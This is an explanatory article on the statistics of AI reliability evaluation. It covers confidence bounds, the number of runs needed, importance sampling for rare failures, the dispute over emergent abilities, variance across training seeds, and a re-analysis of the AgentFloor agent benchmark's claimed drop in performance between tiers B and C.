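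*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo et al., 2026) applies this rule to a system that turns written descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs. A language model writes a design, a commercial checker lists its errors, and the model revises it until the checker finds none. Only 51% of first attempts passed, but all 604 cases passed eventually, which gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/604) = 99.51%. The paper limits this claim to prompts like those in its benchmark and to the mix of four language models tested. The 604 cases are not fully independent, because they consist of the same 151 prompts given to each model. Each model alone passed all 151 of its cases, which gives a lower bound of 98.0%.

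Requiring a perfect score keeps the test short but fails many good models. With a 90% target and 29 runs, a model whose true success rate is 95% gets a perfect score only 23% of the time. Allowing one failure in 46 runs raises its chance of passing to 32%. The evaluator must choose between these plans before testing. If the evaluator plans 29 runs and, after a single failure, extends the test to 46, a model with a success rate of exactly 90% passes 7.2% of the time instead of at most 5%.

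### How many runs does a good model need?

The table above gives the fewest runs that could allow an evaluator to credit a model with reaching the target. An evaluator also wants enough runs that a model above the target will probably be credited. The probability that such a model is credited is the test's power.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 85%, the target is 80%, and the evaluator makes 125 runs. With the two-sided 95% normal interval, the model needs 108 passes to put the lower bound above the target, and it has a 39% chance of getting them. With Wilson or Clopper–Pearson it needs 109, and its chance falls to 29%. So even with the normal interval, a model five points above the target will probably not get credit. The normal interval's lower cut-off gives it more power but also makes it more likely to give false credit to a model at the target.

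The number of runs needed for a chosen power follows from the Wilson check. The observed rate has to exceed τ by z standard errors, calculated at τ. For a model with true success rate p₁ to achieve this 80% of the time, p₁ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that cut-off, this time calculated at p₁. Solving for n gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - \tau}\right)^2.$$

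For an 80% target and 80% power, the formula gives these approximate numbers.

| True success rate | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 3,100 runs | 2,400 runs |
| 85% | 470 runs | 370 runs |
| 90% | 110 runs | 83 runs |
| 95% | 42 runs | 32 runs |

Halving the gap between the model's reliability and the target roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the gap is squared in the denominator of the formula. With 50 runs, an evaluator may be able to credit a model that is far above an 80% target, but is unlikely to be able to credit one at 85%. The number of runs is worth calculating before the test, because with too few, "undetermined" may be the most likely result however the model performs.

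If more runs are too expensive, choosing runs more carefully can sometimes narrow the interval. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) considered LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with five runs planned for each of 880 tasks but a budget of only 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and then repeated 220 randomly chosen tasks. If the two runs of a task usually agree, the missing runs would probably have agreed too, so the interval can be narrower. Compared with picking 1,100 runs at random from the full plan, this gave narrower 95% intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. The interval covers only the average over the 4,400 planned runs, so it does not account for uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark.

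### Why one more run can lower the chance of credit

Passes come in whole numbers, so the pass rate a model needs changes in steps as the test gets longer. The table shows this for an 80% target and exact one-sided 95% bounds.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of credit at a true rate of 80% | Chance of credit at a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 23% |
| 21 | 0 | 0.9% | 11% |
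| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 34% |
| 29 | 1 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 41% |

With 14 to 21 runs, the model must pass every one, so each added run lowers its chance of credit. With 22 runs, it can fail once, which triples the 90% model's chance of credit compared with 21 runs. An evaluator with a budget of about 20 runs should therefore make 14 or 22, because a 20-run test costs more than a 14-run test and is less likely to credit a good model.

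Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in the coverage of the normal interval and called some sample sizes "lucky" and others "unlucky". At a success rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 runs and 90.4% with 18. Better methods can reduce these swings, but Brown and colleagues point out that no method can eliminate them without adding randomness to the decision.

Similar jumps appear when evaluators use observed rates to sort tasks. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that labels a maths problem as difficult for a model if the model solves it in at most 10% of attempts. With N attempts, the rule allows 0.1N successes, rounded down. Ten attempts allow one success, so the cut-off is exactly 10%. Nineteen attempts still allow only one, which lowers the effective cut-off to 5.3%. Twenty attempts allow two, which returns it to 10%.

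As a result, more data can make the labels less reproducible. Chakma and colleagues estimated how a small model's success rates vary across 1,023 problems, and used this to predict how well two independent rounds of labelling would agree. They defined agreement as the number of problems labelled difficult in both rounds divided by the number labelled difficult in at least one. The predicted agreement is 74.2% with 10 attempts per problem but 72.3% with 19. To test the method, they fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data. In both cases, agreement was about three percentage points higher than predicted, within the ranges they had stated.

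Because of the jumps, they define the required number of attempts as the point after which agreement stays above the desired level, even if it briefly got there earlier. Reaching 80% agreement then takes about 40 attempts per problem, 90% takes 242, and 95% takes 2,111, although the last two figures are extrapolated beyond the 128 attempts in their data. These numbers depend on how many problems lie close to the cut-off and would differ for another model or benchmark. The same definition also makes sense for statistical power, unless the evaluator can choose the exact number of runs.

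### Targets as high as 99.999%

About 300,000 runs without a failure are enough to credit a model with 99.999% reliability, but a model that barely exceeds that target will almost certainly fail at least once in that many runs. Measuring its failure rate with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduce the number of runs needed by testing more often where the model tends to fail.

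They used nine templates for grade-school maths problems, each with around 100,000 versions that vary the names and numbers. The three models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each run was a majority vote among several answers to the same problem. The failures clustered heavily. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems with the fraction 2/7. In one about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures came from problems where the field's area was 35.

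The search for these clusters uses a technique called the cross-entropy method. It begins by sampling every name and number with equal probability. After each of ten rounds, it raises the probability of the values that occurred often in failed problems. At the end, it mixes the resulting distribution Q with the original uniform distribution P, so that every problem can still come up. Sampling from Q finds far more failures than the model would normally have, and a correction called importance sampling compensates. Each failure gets a weight w, which is the probability of drawing that problem under P divided by its probability under Q. If N draws produce F failures, the estimated failure rate is

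$$\frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_F}{N}.$$

A failure on a problem that Q selects 50 times as often as P counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose a model always fails 100 of 100,000 problems, and all 100 are in a recognisable group of 1,000. A thousand uniform draws would find one failure on average, which is too few to estimate the rate well. If half the draws came from the group instead, a thousand draws would find about 50 failures, and the estimate would have a relative error of about 14%. Uniform sampling would need about 53,000 draws to be as precise.

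The largest saving in the study, a factor of 156 for Gemini on the fruit template with 16 votes per problem, was exceptional. For the same model and template, the saving was a factor of 2.75 with eight votes, and there was hardly any with four. More votes remove random slips and leave the systematic errors, which are easier to target. Across the 17 combinations of model and template for which Kim and colleagues report a saving at the largest number of votes, the median is a factor of 4.6 when the uniform distribution makes up a tenth of the mixture. On a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out, the method saved nothing.

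The savings may also be smaller in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues calculated them from the most efficient of many combinations of sample sizes, and kept only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true failure rate in at least 98 of 100 repetitions. They could check this because they had stored answers to the problems and could calculate the true rate almost exactly, but an evaluator with a new model cannot make this check. Kim and colleagues' intervals for the weighted estimate also use the normal approximation, which is unreliable when the sample contains few failures.

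The method needs a population of problems that the evaluator can sample with known probabilities. Templates provide one, but a collection of real customer requests usually has no adjustable parts. The method also adjusts each name or number separately, so it is less suited to failures that depend on a particular combination of values. Where these conditions hold, it can distinguish models that look the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one template with 16 votes, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time.

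The method learns only from failures, so it does not work for the most reliable models. With eight votes per problem, gpt-oss-20b had no failures in 100,000 runs on four of the templates, and Gemini had none on five. The evaluator must then use the all-success rule, and 100,000 independent flawless runs give a one-sided 95% bound of 99.997%, just short of five nines (99.999%). Kim and colleagues report a tighter limit for such cases, a failure rate of at most 0.00053% with 99% confidence, based on a million simulated runs. The simulation reuses between 16 and 40 stored answers per problem, so the runs are not independent and the limit is probably too optimistic.

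## Can a target create a jump that the model's performance does not have?

Suppose an evaluator tests a family of models of increasing size and records which ones reach an 80% success rate. The small models don't and the large ones do, so the verdict changes from no to yes at some size. This change would occur however slowly the success rate rose from below 80% to above it, so it isn't evidence of a jump in performance.

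To find out whether performance jumps, the evaluator has to vary the target. If the success rate jumps from 30% to 95% between two neighbouring model sizes, the switch from failing to passing happens at the same size for every target between those rates. If the success rate climbs gradually, raising the target moves the switch to a larger model.

### How far the step moves

A logistic curve is a convenient description of a success rate p that rises with the number of parameters N:

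$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log_2 N.$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, and each doubling of model size adds the slope b to it. One doubling raises a 50% success rate to 62% if b is 0.5 and to 98% if b is 4.

Solving for the sizes that reach two targets τ₁ and τ₂ gives the number of doublings between them:

$$d = \frac{1}{b}\left(\ln\frac{\tau_2}{1-\tau_2} - \ln\frac{\tau_1}{1-\tau_1}\right).$$

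For targets of 60% and 90%, this is (2.20 − 0.41)/b, or 1.79/b. If b = 0.5, the two sizes are 3.6 doublings apart, so the model that reaches 90% is about twelve times as large as the one that reaches 60%. If b = 4, they are 0.45 doublings apart, and the larger model is only 1.4 times the size of the smaller one.

The table shows two model families with these slopes. Both have a success rate of 50% at 8 billion parameters.

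| Parameters | Success rate, b = 0.5 | Success rate, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38% | 2% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 16 billion | 62% | 98% |
| 32 billion | 73% | 99.97% |
| 64 billion | 82% | over 99.99% |
| 128 billion | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 256 billion | 92% | over 99.99% |

In the steep family, the 16-billion-parameter model is the smallest to reach each of the 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% targets. In the gradual family, the smallest models to reach those targets have 16, 32, 64 and 256 billion parameters, respectively. An evaluator who reported only whether each model reached the 80% target would see a single step in both families and could not tell which one improved gradually.

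The same arithmetic applies when the horizontal axis is task difficulty, which is why METR's time horizons are shorter at 80% success than at 50%. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the breaking points that Islam and colleagues reported for logic puzzles whether a model collapsed soon afterwards or declined slowly, because the researchers usually stopped testing there.

Two complications affect the distance between steps. The first is that the lower-bound rule widens it. With 100 runs per model and one-sided 95% bounds, a model needs 69 passes for credit at 60% and 96 passes for credit at 90%. To have an even chance of reaching those scores, it needs true success rates of about 68% and 95%, respectively. These rates are 2.25/b doublings apart, while 60% and 90% are 1.79/b apart. For the gradual family, the gap in size grows from 12-fold to more than 20-fold. To measure how steep the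 rise is, an evaluator should therefore fit a curve to the observed rates and use the lower bound only to decide which models get credit.

The second complication is a ceiling on the score. If 8% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and impossible to pass, even a perfect model scores 92%. The sizes that reach 60% and 90% are then 3.2/b doublings apart, because gaining the last few points below the ceiling takes a large increase in size. Targets close to a ceiling make a steep rise look gradual, so the comparison works best with targets well below it.

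### When the models are far apart in size

Widely spaced model sizes have the opposite effect. If the gradual family in the table had only two members, with 8 and 256 billion parameters, their success rates would be 50% and 92%. The step would fall between the same two models for every target from 51% to 92%, as it does in the steep family.

The result still puts a lower bound on the slope b. The success rate takes 1.79/b doublings to rise from 60% to 90%, so if it passes both within a gap of g doublings, b is at least 1.79/g. A 32-fold gap is five doublings and shows only that b is at least 0.36, which is true even of the gradual family. A twofold gap would show that b is at least 1.8. To establish a slope of 4, the evaluator would need models within a factor of 1.4 of each other, and few developers release them that close together.

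*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites the results of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models, on adding three-digit numbers as a striking case of a sudden jump. The model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. But going from 13 to 175 billion parameters takes 3.75 doublings in size, while going from 6 to 13 billion takes only 1.1. In log-odds, performance rose by about 1.9 per doubling from 6 to 13 billion parameters and by only 1.0 per doubling from 13 to 175 billion. The first slope is rough, because a score of 1% rests on few correct answers. Still, there is no sign in these three scores that progress sped up where the jump appears to be.

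### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such jumps since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work uses. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, no model did better than guessing until Google scaled PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

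The threshold in this definition is low, since a model only has to beat chance. By that threshold, Wei and colleagues find that GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic appears at 13 billion parameters. With a target of 80%, it would appear at 175 billion, based on the addition scores above. Both sizes are correct for their thresholds, which is a good reason to state the threshold when saying that an ability "appears" at some size.

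Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a model succeeds only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p³⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
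|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |

A nine-point improvement on each step takes the model from almost never finishing the task to finishing it three times out of four. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching of long answers can make compounding small gains look like emergence. They considered this explanation incomplete because some jumps were on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. But their list of abilities includes a pattern that fits the explanation. GPT-3 could add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but needed 175 billion for four- and five-digit numbers.

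According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by edit distance, which gives partial credit for each correct part of the answer, and reported smooth, predictable improvement. They also argued that small models are often better than chance, but that the tests are too short to detect this. A model with a true success rate of 1% scores zero on a 50-question test 61% of the time, so a slow rise from near zero can look flat.

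Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. They point out that 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and that a model answering 2724 has only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. They also object that a logarithmic vertical axis flattens the visible jump from below 10% to nearly 100%. The first objection shows that edit distance is a poor measure of whether a model can add, but it does not refute the main argument, because a gradual improvement in accuracy on each digit would still produce a sudden improvement in accuracy on whole sums.

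Berti and colleagues also criticise a score that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to search for emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. The score is the difference between the best and worst results in a family of models, divided by the median difference between neighbouring models, and it has to exceed 100 to count as emergence. Berti and colleagues find this too strict. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, for example, the emergence score is only 85/10 = 8.5, although the last model is plainly far ahead. The threshold may well be too strict, but a more basic problem is that the score ignores how much larger each model is than the one before. If the fourth model is a hundred times the size of the third, those results are compatible with a gradual rise.

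Strict scoring is often the right choice for an evaluator with a reliability target. A user who needs all 30 steps done correctly gains very little when a model's per-step accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but a great deal when it rises from 98% to 99%. Partial credit is more useful for forecasting because it measures progress that does not yet benefit such a user.

Requiring many steps also affects some parts of the curve much more than others. Suppose the log-odds of getting a single step right rise by 0.5 with each doubling of model size. The table shows how much larger a model must be to move from one success rate to another.

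| | From 1% to 60% | From 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One-step task | about 1,000-fold | 12-fold |
| Thirty-step task | 23-fold | 9-fold |

Performance on the thirty-step task rises from zero far more abruptly, but the distance between the 60% and 90% targets hardly changes. An evaluator who compared those two targets would still find a ninefold gap and correctly conclude that performance rises gradually in that range. The dispute over emergence is mostly about the initial rise, whereas most reliability targets are in the upper part of the curve.

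### Take-offs that survive a smoother metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps that remained under a continuous metric, so strict scoring does not cause every jump. They plotted performance against pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts the text it learns from) instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens (word fragments), saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on twelve sets of questions in English and Chinese.

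On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the maths test GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and it began to improve at the same point as accuracy. The other was the Brier score, the summed squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, for which lower is better. It fell even before the loss reached 2.2, which might seem to support Schaeffer and his co-authors. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has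 a Brier score of

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75,$$

and before the tipping point the models did no better than this. They were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answer was right.

This is good evidence that some take-offs are not caused by pass/fail scoring alone, at least on multiple-choice exams. Du and colleagues did not rescore the maths tests this way, though the product-of-steps argument is strongest for multi-step maths. The 2.2 figure also depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it does not apply directly to another developer's models.

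Their result also weakens the idea that an ability appears at a particular model size. A smaller model trained on more data can reach the same loss as a larger one, and Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. The smallest model size that reaches a target therefore depends on the model family and how the model was trained.

Later studies have found evidence both for and against real jumps in performance. Berti and colleagues' survey describes a 2025 study by Gu and co-authors, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain share of biographies in the mix, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds also appeared in the validation loss, a continuous metric. Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in the survey, analysed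 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve.

Both results can be right. Sun and Wang pooled models from many developers. If each family's performance jumped at a different model size, between 3 and 70 billion parameters, the average over all families would still rise gradually. So a smooth average over thousands of models does not show that any single family improves smoothly.

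### Why the same recipe can look abrupt or gradual

Even within one model family, a graph of performance against size usually has one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained each model again, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training data.

Because this takes too much compute for large models, Zhao and colleagues started with small ones trained from scratch. One task was adding long numbers. They trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The models wrote the answer backwards, with hints that marked the position of each digit. For another task, they trained models to count in sequences of up to 30 and tested them on sequences of 60. They varied the models' depth and width separately, and trained 200 models of each size for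 addition and 250 for counting.

At many sizes, some models handled the longer problems well and others did badly, with few in between, even though models of the same size shared the same training recipe. As size increased, the most common result jumped from low to high. The share of models scoring above 20% and the average score of those models rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two and three layers.

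The shape of a graph with one model per size therefore depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues drew such a graph for each seed on the counting task. At the extremes, seed 93 gave a sudden jump and seed 205 gave an almost straight line. They note that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so neither seed is special and each graph is in effect a series of independent draws.

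Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs learn a skill at five successively larger model sizes, and that a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 57% chance of a clean jump, where every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The jump is most likely to come just before or just after the middle size, with a 20% chance of each, but it can also come between the two smallest or the two largest sizes. There is also a 41% chance that some model fails where a smaller one succeeded. Changing the target would not reveal that the result depends on chance in this way. If failed models score near zero and successful ones near 100%, a clean jump appears at the same size for every target between those scores, even though it could move if the developer trained the models again.

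Zhao and colleagues also checked whether pass/fail scoring had created the clusters. They still found two clusters when they replaced exact matching with a continuous error score, which was the largest loss on any single token of each answer, averaged over the problems.

One change with size was abrupt across the training runs. No addition model with fewer than three layers, or fewer than two attention heads per layer (the components that let a model relate different parts of its input), learned to handle longer numbers. Some larger models did, although most runs still failed. So there are at least two sizes to report: the smallest at which training can succeed and the smallest at which it usually does, and a graph with one model per size may show neither.

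In the second part of the study, Zhao and colleagues used real language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001).

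Guessing among four options gives 25%, so these clusters differ mainly in whether the model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. Models in the upper cluster were not necessarily good at the exam. With the 10% mixture, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around the level of guessing or better, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to their size. But those models also went through the training data five times, and the smaller ones only twice, so extra training may account for part of the difference.

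A third experiment shows that the effect of a target depends on where the scores cluster. Small models learned to turn English statements into questions. Their training examples fit both the correct rule and a rule based only on word order. On the test sentences, a model would score 100% if it had learned the correct rule and zero if it had learned the other. The scores of three-layer models formed one cluster around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero. A typical three-layer model therefore passes a target of 60% but fails a target of 90%. A typical six-layer model passes both, and the six-layer models that scored zero fail both.

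How far this carries over to the largest models is an open question, because nobody retrains them dozens of times. Replacing the last layers of a trained model is only a rough substitute for training a new one. For smaller models, it is clearer that a claim about all models of a given size needs several training runs, because testing one trained model supports a claim only about that model. To show with 95% confidence that at least 80% of training runs produce a capable model, a developer would need 14 successes in 14 runs, by the same arithmetic as for runs on tasks.

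### Changing the target, the metric or the confidence level

People who call a jump "robust" may mean that it remained after they changed the target, the metric or the confidence level. These are different checks, and a result can pass one and fail another.

Trying several targets shows how steeply the success rate rises under one metric, but the rise may be gradual under another. Suppose that a model's probability of giving the right answer rises from 45% to 55% on every question of a true/false test. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so its score jumps from 0 to 100%. It reaches targets of 60% and 90% at the same point, so changing the target doesn't remove the jump. The jump disappears if the metric is the probability of the right answer, which rises by only ten points. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the rise in score less extreme.

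Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores began to rise above the level of guessing at the same point under a continuous metric, so the metric did not create this take-off. But the take-off was not a jump to high reliability, because performance then improved gradually as the loss fell. A model could therefore reach 60% and 90% at very different losses.

Changing the confidence level tests only whether there are enough data for the verdict. With 100 runs and a target of 80%, a model needs 86 passes for credit at one-sided 90% confidence, 87 at 95%, and 90 at 99%. In the gradual family, where b is 0.5, a model with a 50% chance of credit at 99% confidence is about 1.7 times as large as one with a 50% chance at 90% confidence. With 1,000 runs per model, it is about 1.1 times as large. This ratio approaches 1 with more runs, but the model that reaches 90% reliability is still twelve times as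 large as the one that reaches 60%. Verdicts can therefore be stable across the usual confidence levels even when a family improves gradually.

A model family whose performance rises steeply can also fail the confidence check. At 99% confidence, an 80% target requires 21 flawless runs instead of 14, so an evaluator with 14 runs per model could not conclude that any model had reached the target.

Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, show how a boundary can slide when only a required level of certainty changes. They trained small classifiers, such as logistic regressions and simple neural networks, on five standard data sets, with 200 random seeds for each setting. If a single training run reaches the desired accuracy with probability P, the number of runs needed to reach it at least once with probability z is

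$$R = \frac{\ln(1-z)}{\ln(1-P)},$$

rounded up. One run is enough only when P is at least z. As the desired accuracy rises, P falls, and at some accuracy one run stops being enough. For a small neural network on a data set called E-coli, with z at 99%, that happened just above 96% accuracy on the training data. At 99% accuracy, the network needed almost 500 runs.

The position of this boundary depends on z as well as the classifier. Poli and Yilmaz explain that lowering z to 90% would move the boundary to a higher accuracy, and raising z to 99.9% would move it to a lower one. They derive this from the formula and do not measure how far the boundary moves. They call z a confidence parameter, but it is the required chance that at least one of several training runs succeeds, not the confidence level of an interval, and collecting more data does not remove its effect. Separately, there is considerable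 uncertainty about P. Even if all 200 seeds succeeded, the one-sided 95% lower bound for P would be 98.5%, too low to show that P is at least 99%.

The formula also applies to the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. If 30% of training runs at some size learn a skill, a developer who trains 13 models of that size has a 99% chance of getting at least one with the skill. The size of the smallest model that reaches a target can therefore depend on how many models the developer trains at each size. Picking the best of 13 also favours a model that was lucky in the test, so the evaluator needs fresh test runs before crediting it.

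## Does the break reported in AgentFloor survive a change of target?

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) is a benchmark of how much of an AI agent's work a small model can do. It has 30 tasks in six tiers of rising difficulty. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5. For each tier, they looked for the smallest model whose lower bound clears a target of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. They report a cliff between tiers B and C that holds for any reasonable target in this range.

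The AgentFloor data support only part of this claim. No open-weight model earns credit on tier C or above at any of the four targets, but at the 80% and 90% targets, none earns credit on tier B either.

### The tasks and the runs

Each tier adds one new demand.

| Tier | What the model has to do | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 1 |
| A | Call one tool | 2 |
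| B | Call two tools in sequence, feeding the first result into the second call | 4 |
| C | Choose what to do next based on an intermediate result | 6 |
| D | Combine several sources and recover from conflicts between them | 8 |
| E | Plan over many steps under constraints that stay in force | 10 |

The tools are eight simple functions, such as looking up a record or checking a constraint, and they work on a small fixed database. Each tier has five tasks, and each task comes in five wordings. Every open-weight model attempted each wording five times at temperature 0, for 125 runs per tier. GPT-5 made 45 runs on most tiers and 49 on tier E.

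A run passes only if the final answer is right, any required submission is valid, the model made the required tool calls, and it did nothing forbidden, such as inventing a tool. The test program recognises tool calls only in the model's built-in format, so it does not count a correct call written as ordinary text.

Karmakar and Chatterjee calculate two-sided 95% intervals with a bootstrap that resamples repeats and wordings but not tasks, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about untested tasks.

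### The smallest credited model at each target

Applying the lower-bound rule to the published intervals gives these results.

| Tier | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Mistral Small 3.2 24B |
| A | Qwen3 1.7B | Granite 4 3B | Ministral 3 3B | Gemma 4 E4B (4B) |
| B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 2B | none | none |
| C | none | none | none | none |
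| D | none | none | none | none |
| E | none | none | none | none |

The paper's table stops at a target of 80%, and two of the paper's statements about which models meet a target do not match its intervals. Karmakar and Chatterjee write that a model with fewer than 5 billion parameters is enough for A0 and A at any target up to 90%. But the smallest model that qualifies for A0 at 90% has 24 billion parameters, because Nemotron's lower bound is only 87%. According to a note on their chart, a 32-billion-parameter model also clears tier B at 80%. The only model of that size, Qwen3 32B, scored 72% on tier B, with an interval from 64% to 80%. The note may refer to a separate test with the model's reasoning mode switched off, in which it scored 12 points higher, but in both the main text and the table, no model clears B at 80%.

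### The place where credit stops

At targets of 60% and 70%, credit stops between tiers B and C, as Karmakar and Chatterjee say. At 80%, which they call the standard bar, and at 90%, it stops between A and B. So the break between B and C appears in the credit table at only half of the targets they tried.

Lower targets move the stopping point to a higher tier. According to the published intervals, the highest tier on which any open-weight model earns credit is A for targets from 79% to 92%, B from 51% to 78%, C from 29% to 50%, and D from 11% to 28%. B has the widest range, but only slightly wider than C's. The conclusion that C never clears also depends on starting at 60%, since Gemma 4 26B has a lower bound of 50% on C and would earn credit at a target of 50%.

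A general conclusion can hold at every cut-off tried even when a more specific one does not. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined pairs of models on a leaderboard based on the MMLU exam. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average also had a meaningful lead, won on most subjects, and stayed ahead when a few subjects were removed. Changing the cut-off for any one check substantially changed how many pairs failed it. But whatever the cut-off, more than 30% of pairs failed at least one check, so the conclusion that many rankings are fragile held. In AgentFloor, tiers C, D and E earn no credit at any of the four targets, but credit does not always stop just below C.

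### Evidence for a drop between B and C

There is better evidence for a drop in the success rates themselves.

| Tier | Average of the 16 open-weight models | Best of the 16 | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 72% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| A | 72% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| B | 57% | 84% | 72% | 82% |
| C | 23% | 59% | 59% | 51% |
| D | 13% | 36% | 32% | 42% |
| E | 2% | 16% | 0% | 10% |

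The average score falls by 34 points from tier B to tier C, about twice as much as between any other neighbouring tiers. Fifteen of the 16 models scored lower on C than on B, and the other scored zero on every tier. For a typical model in this group, the drop is real and does not depend on any target.

The best score in each tier falls more evenly from A to E, by 12, 25, 23 and 20 points. Gemma 4 26B, which had the highest overall score of the 16 models, lost 13 points from B to C, less than it lost from A to B or from C to D. A tier has a smallest credited model only if at least one model is good enough, so whether it earns credit depends on its best models, and their scores show no single sharp drop.

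Part of the drop may come from longer tasks, since errors compound when a task succeeds only if every step does. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, use this rule to choose models for agents. AgentFloor allows four steps on B and six on C. If the steps a task needs grow in the same proportion, a model that succeeds at rate p on B should succeed at rate p<sup>1.5</sup> on C. For Gemma 4 26B this gives 61%, close to the 59% it scored. Averaged over all 16 models it gives 46%, about twice the actual 23%. Length could explain Gemma's drop but only about a third of the average drop. Most of these models also seem to have difficulty branching on an intermediate result. The calculation is rough because the step limits may exceed the number of steps a task requires.

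The size of the drop also depends on which tasks represent each tier. Each tier has five tasks, so one task accounts for 20 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 80% on A0 because it failed all nine runs of one task, an incident summary, and passed every run of the other four. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that it had paraphrased the source in technical terms that their keyword check did not recognise. A different choice of five tasks might have given GPT-5 a perfect score on A0, or made the gap between B and C noticeably smaller or larger.

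The tiers also have no natural scale. Model sizes can be compared in doublings, but there is no similar measure of how much harder tier C is than tier B, so varying the target cannot show whether performance falls steeply or the tasks get much harder at that point.

### What the upper bounds add

In the table of smallest credited models, "none" can mean that every model is below the target or that the data are inconclusive. The upper bounds help distinguish these cases. The next table counts the 16 open-weight models by verdict.

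| Tier and target | Credited | Undetermined | Below the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 60% | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| B, 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| B, 80% | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| B, 90% | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| C, 60% | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| C, 70% and above | 0 | 0 | 16 |

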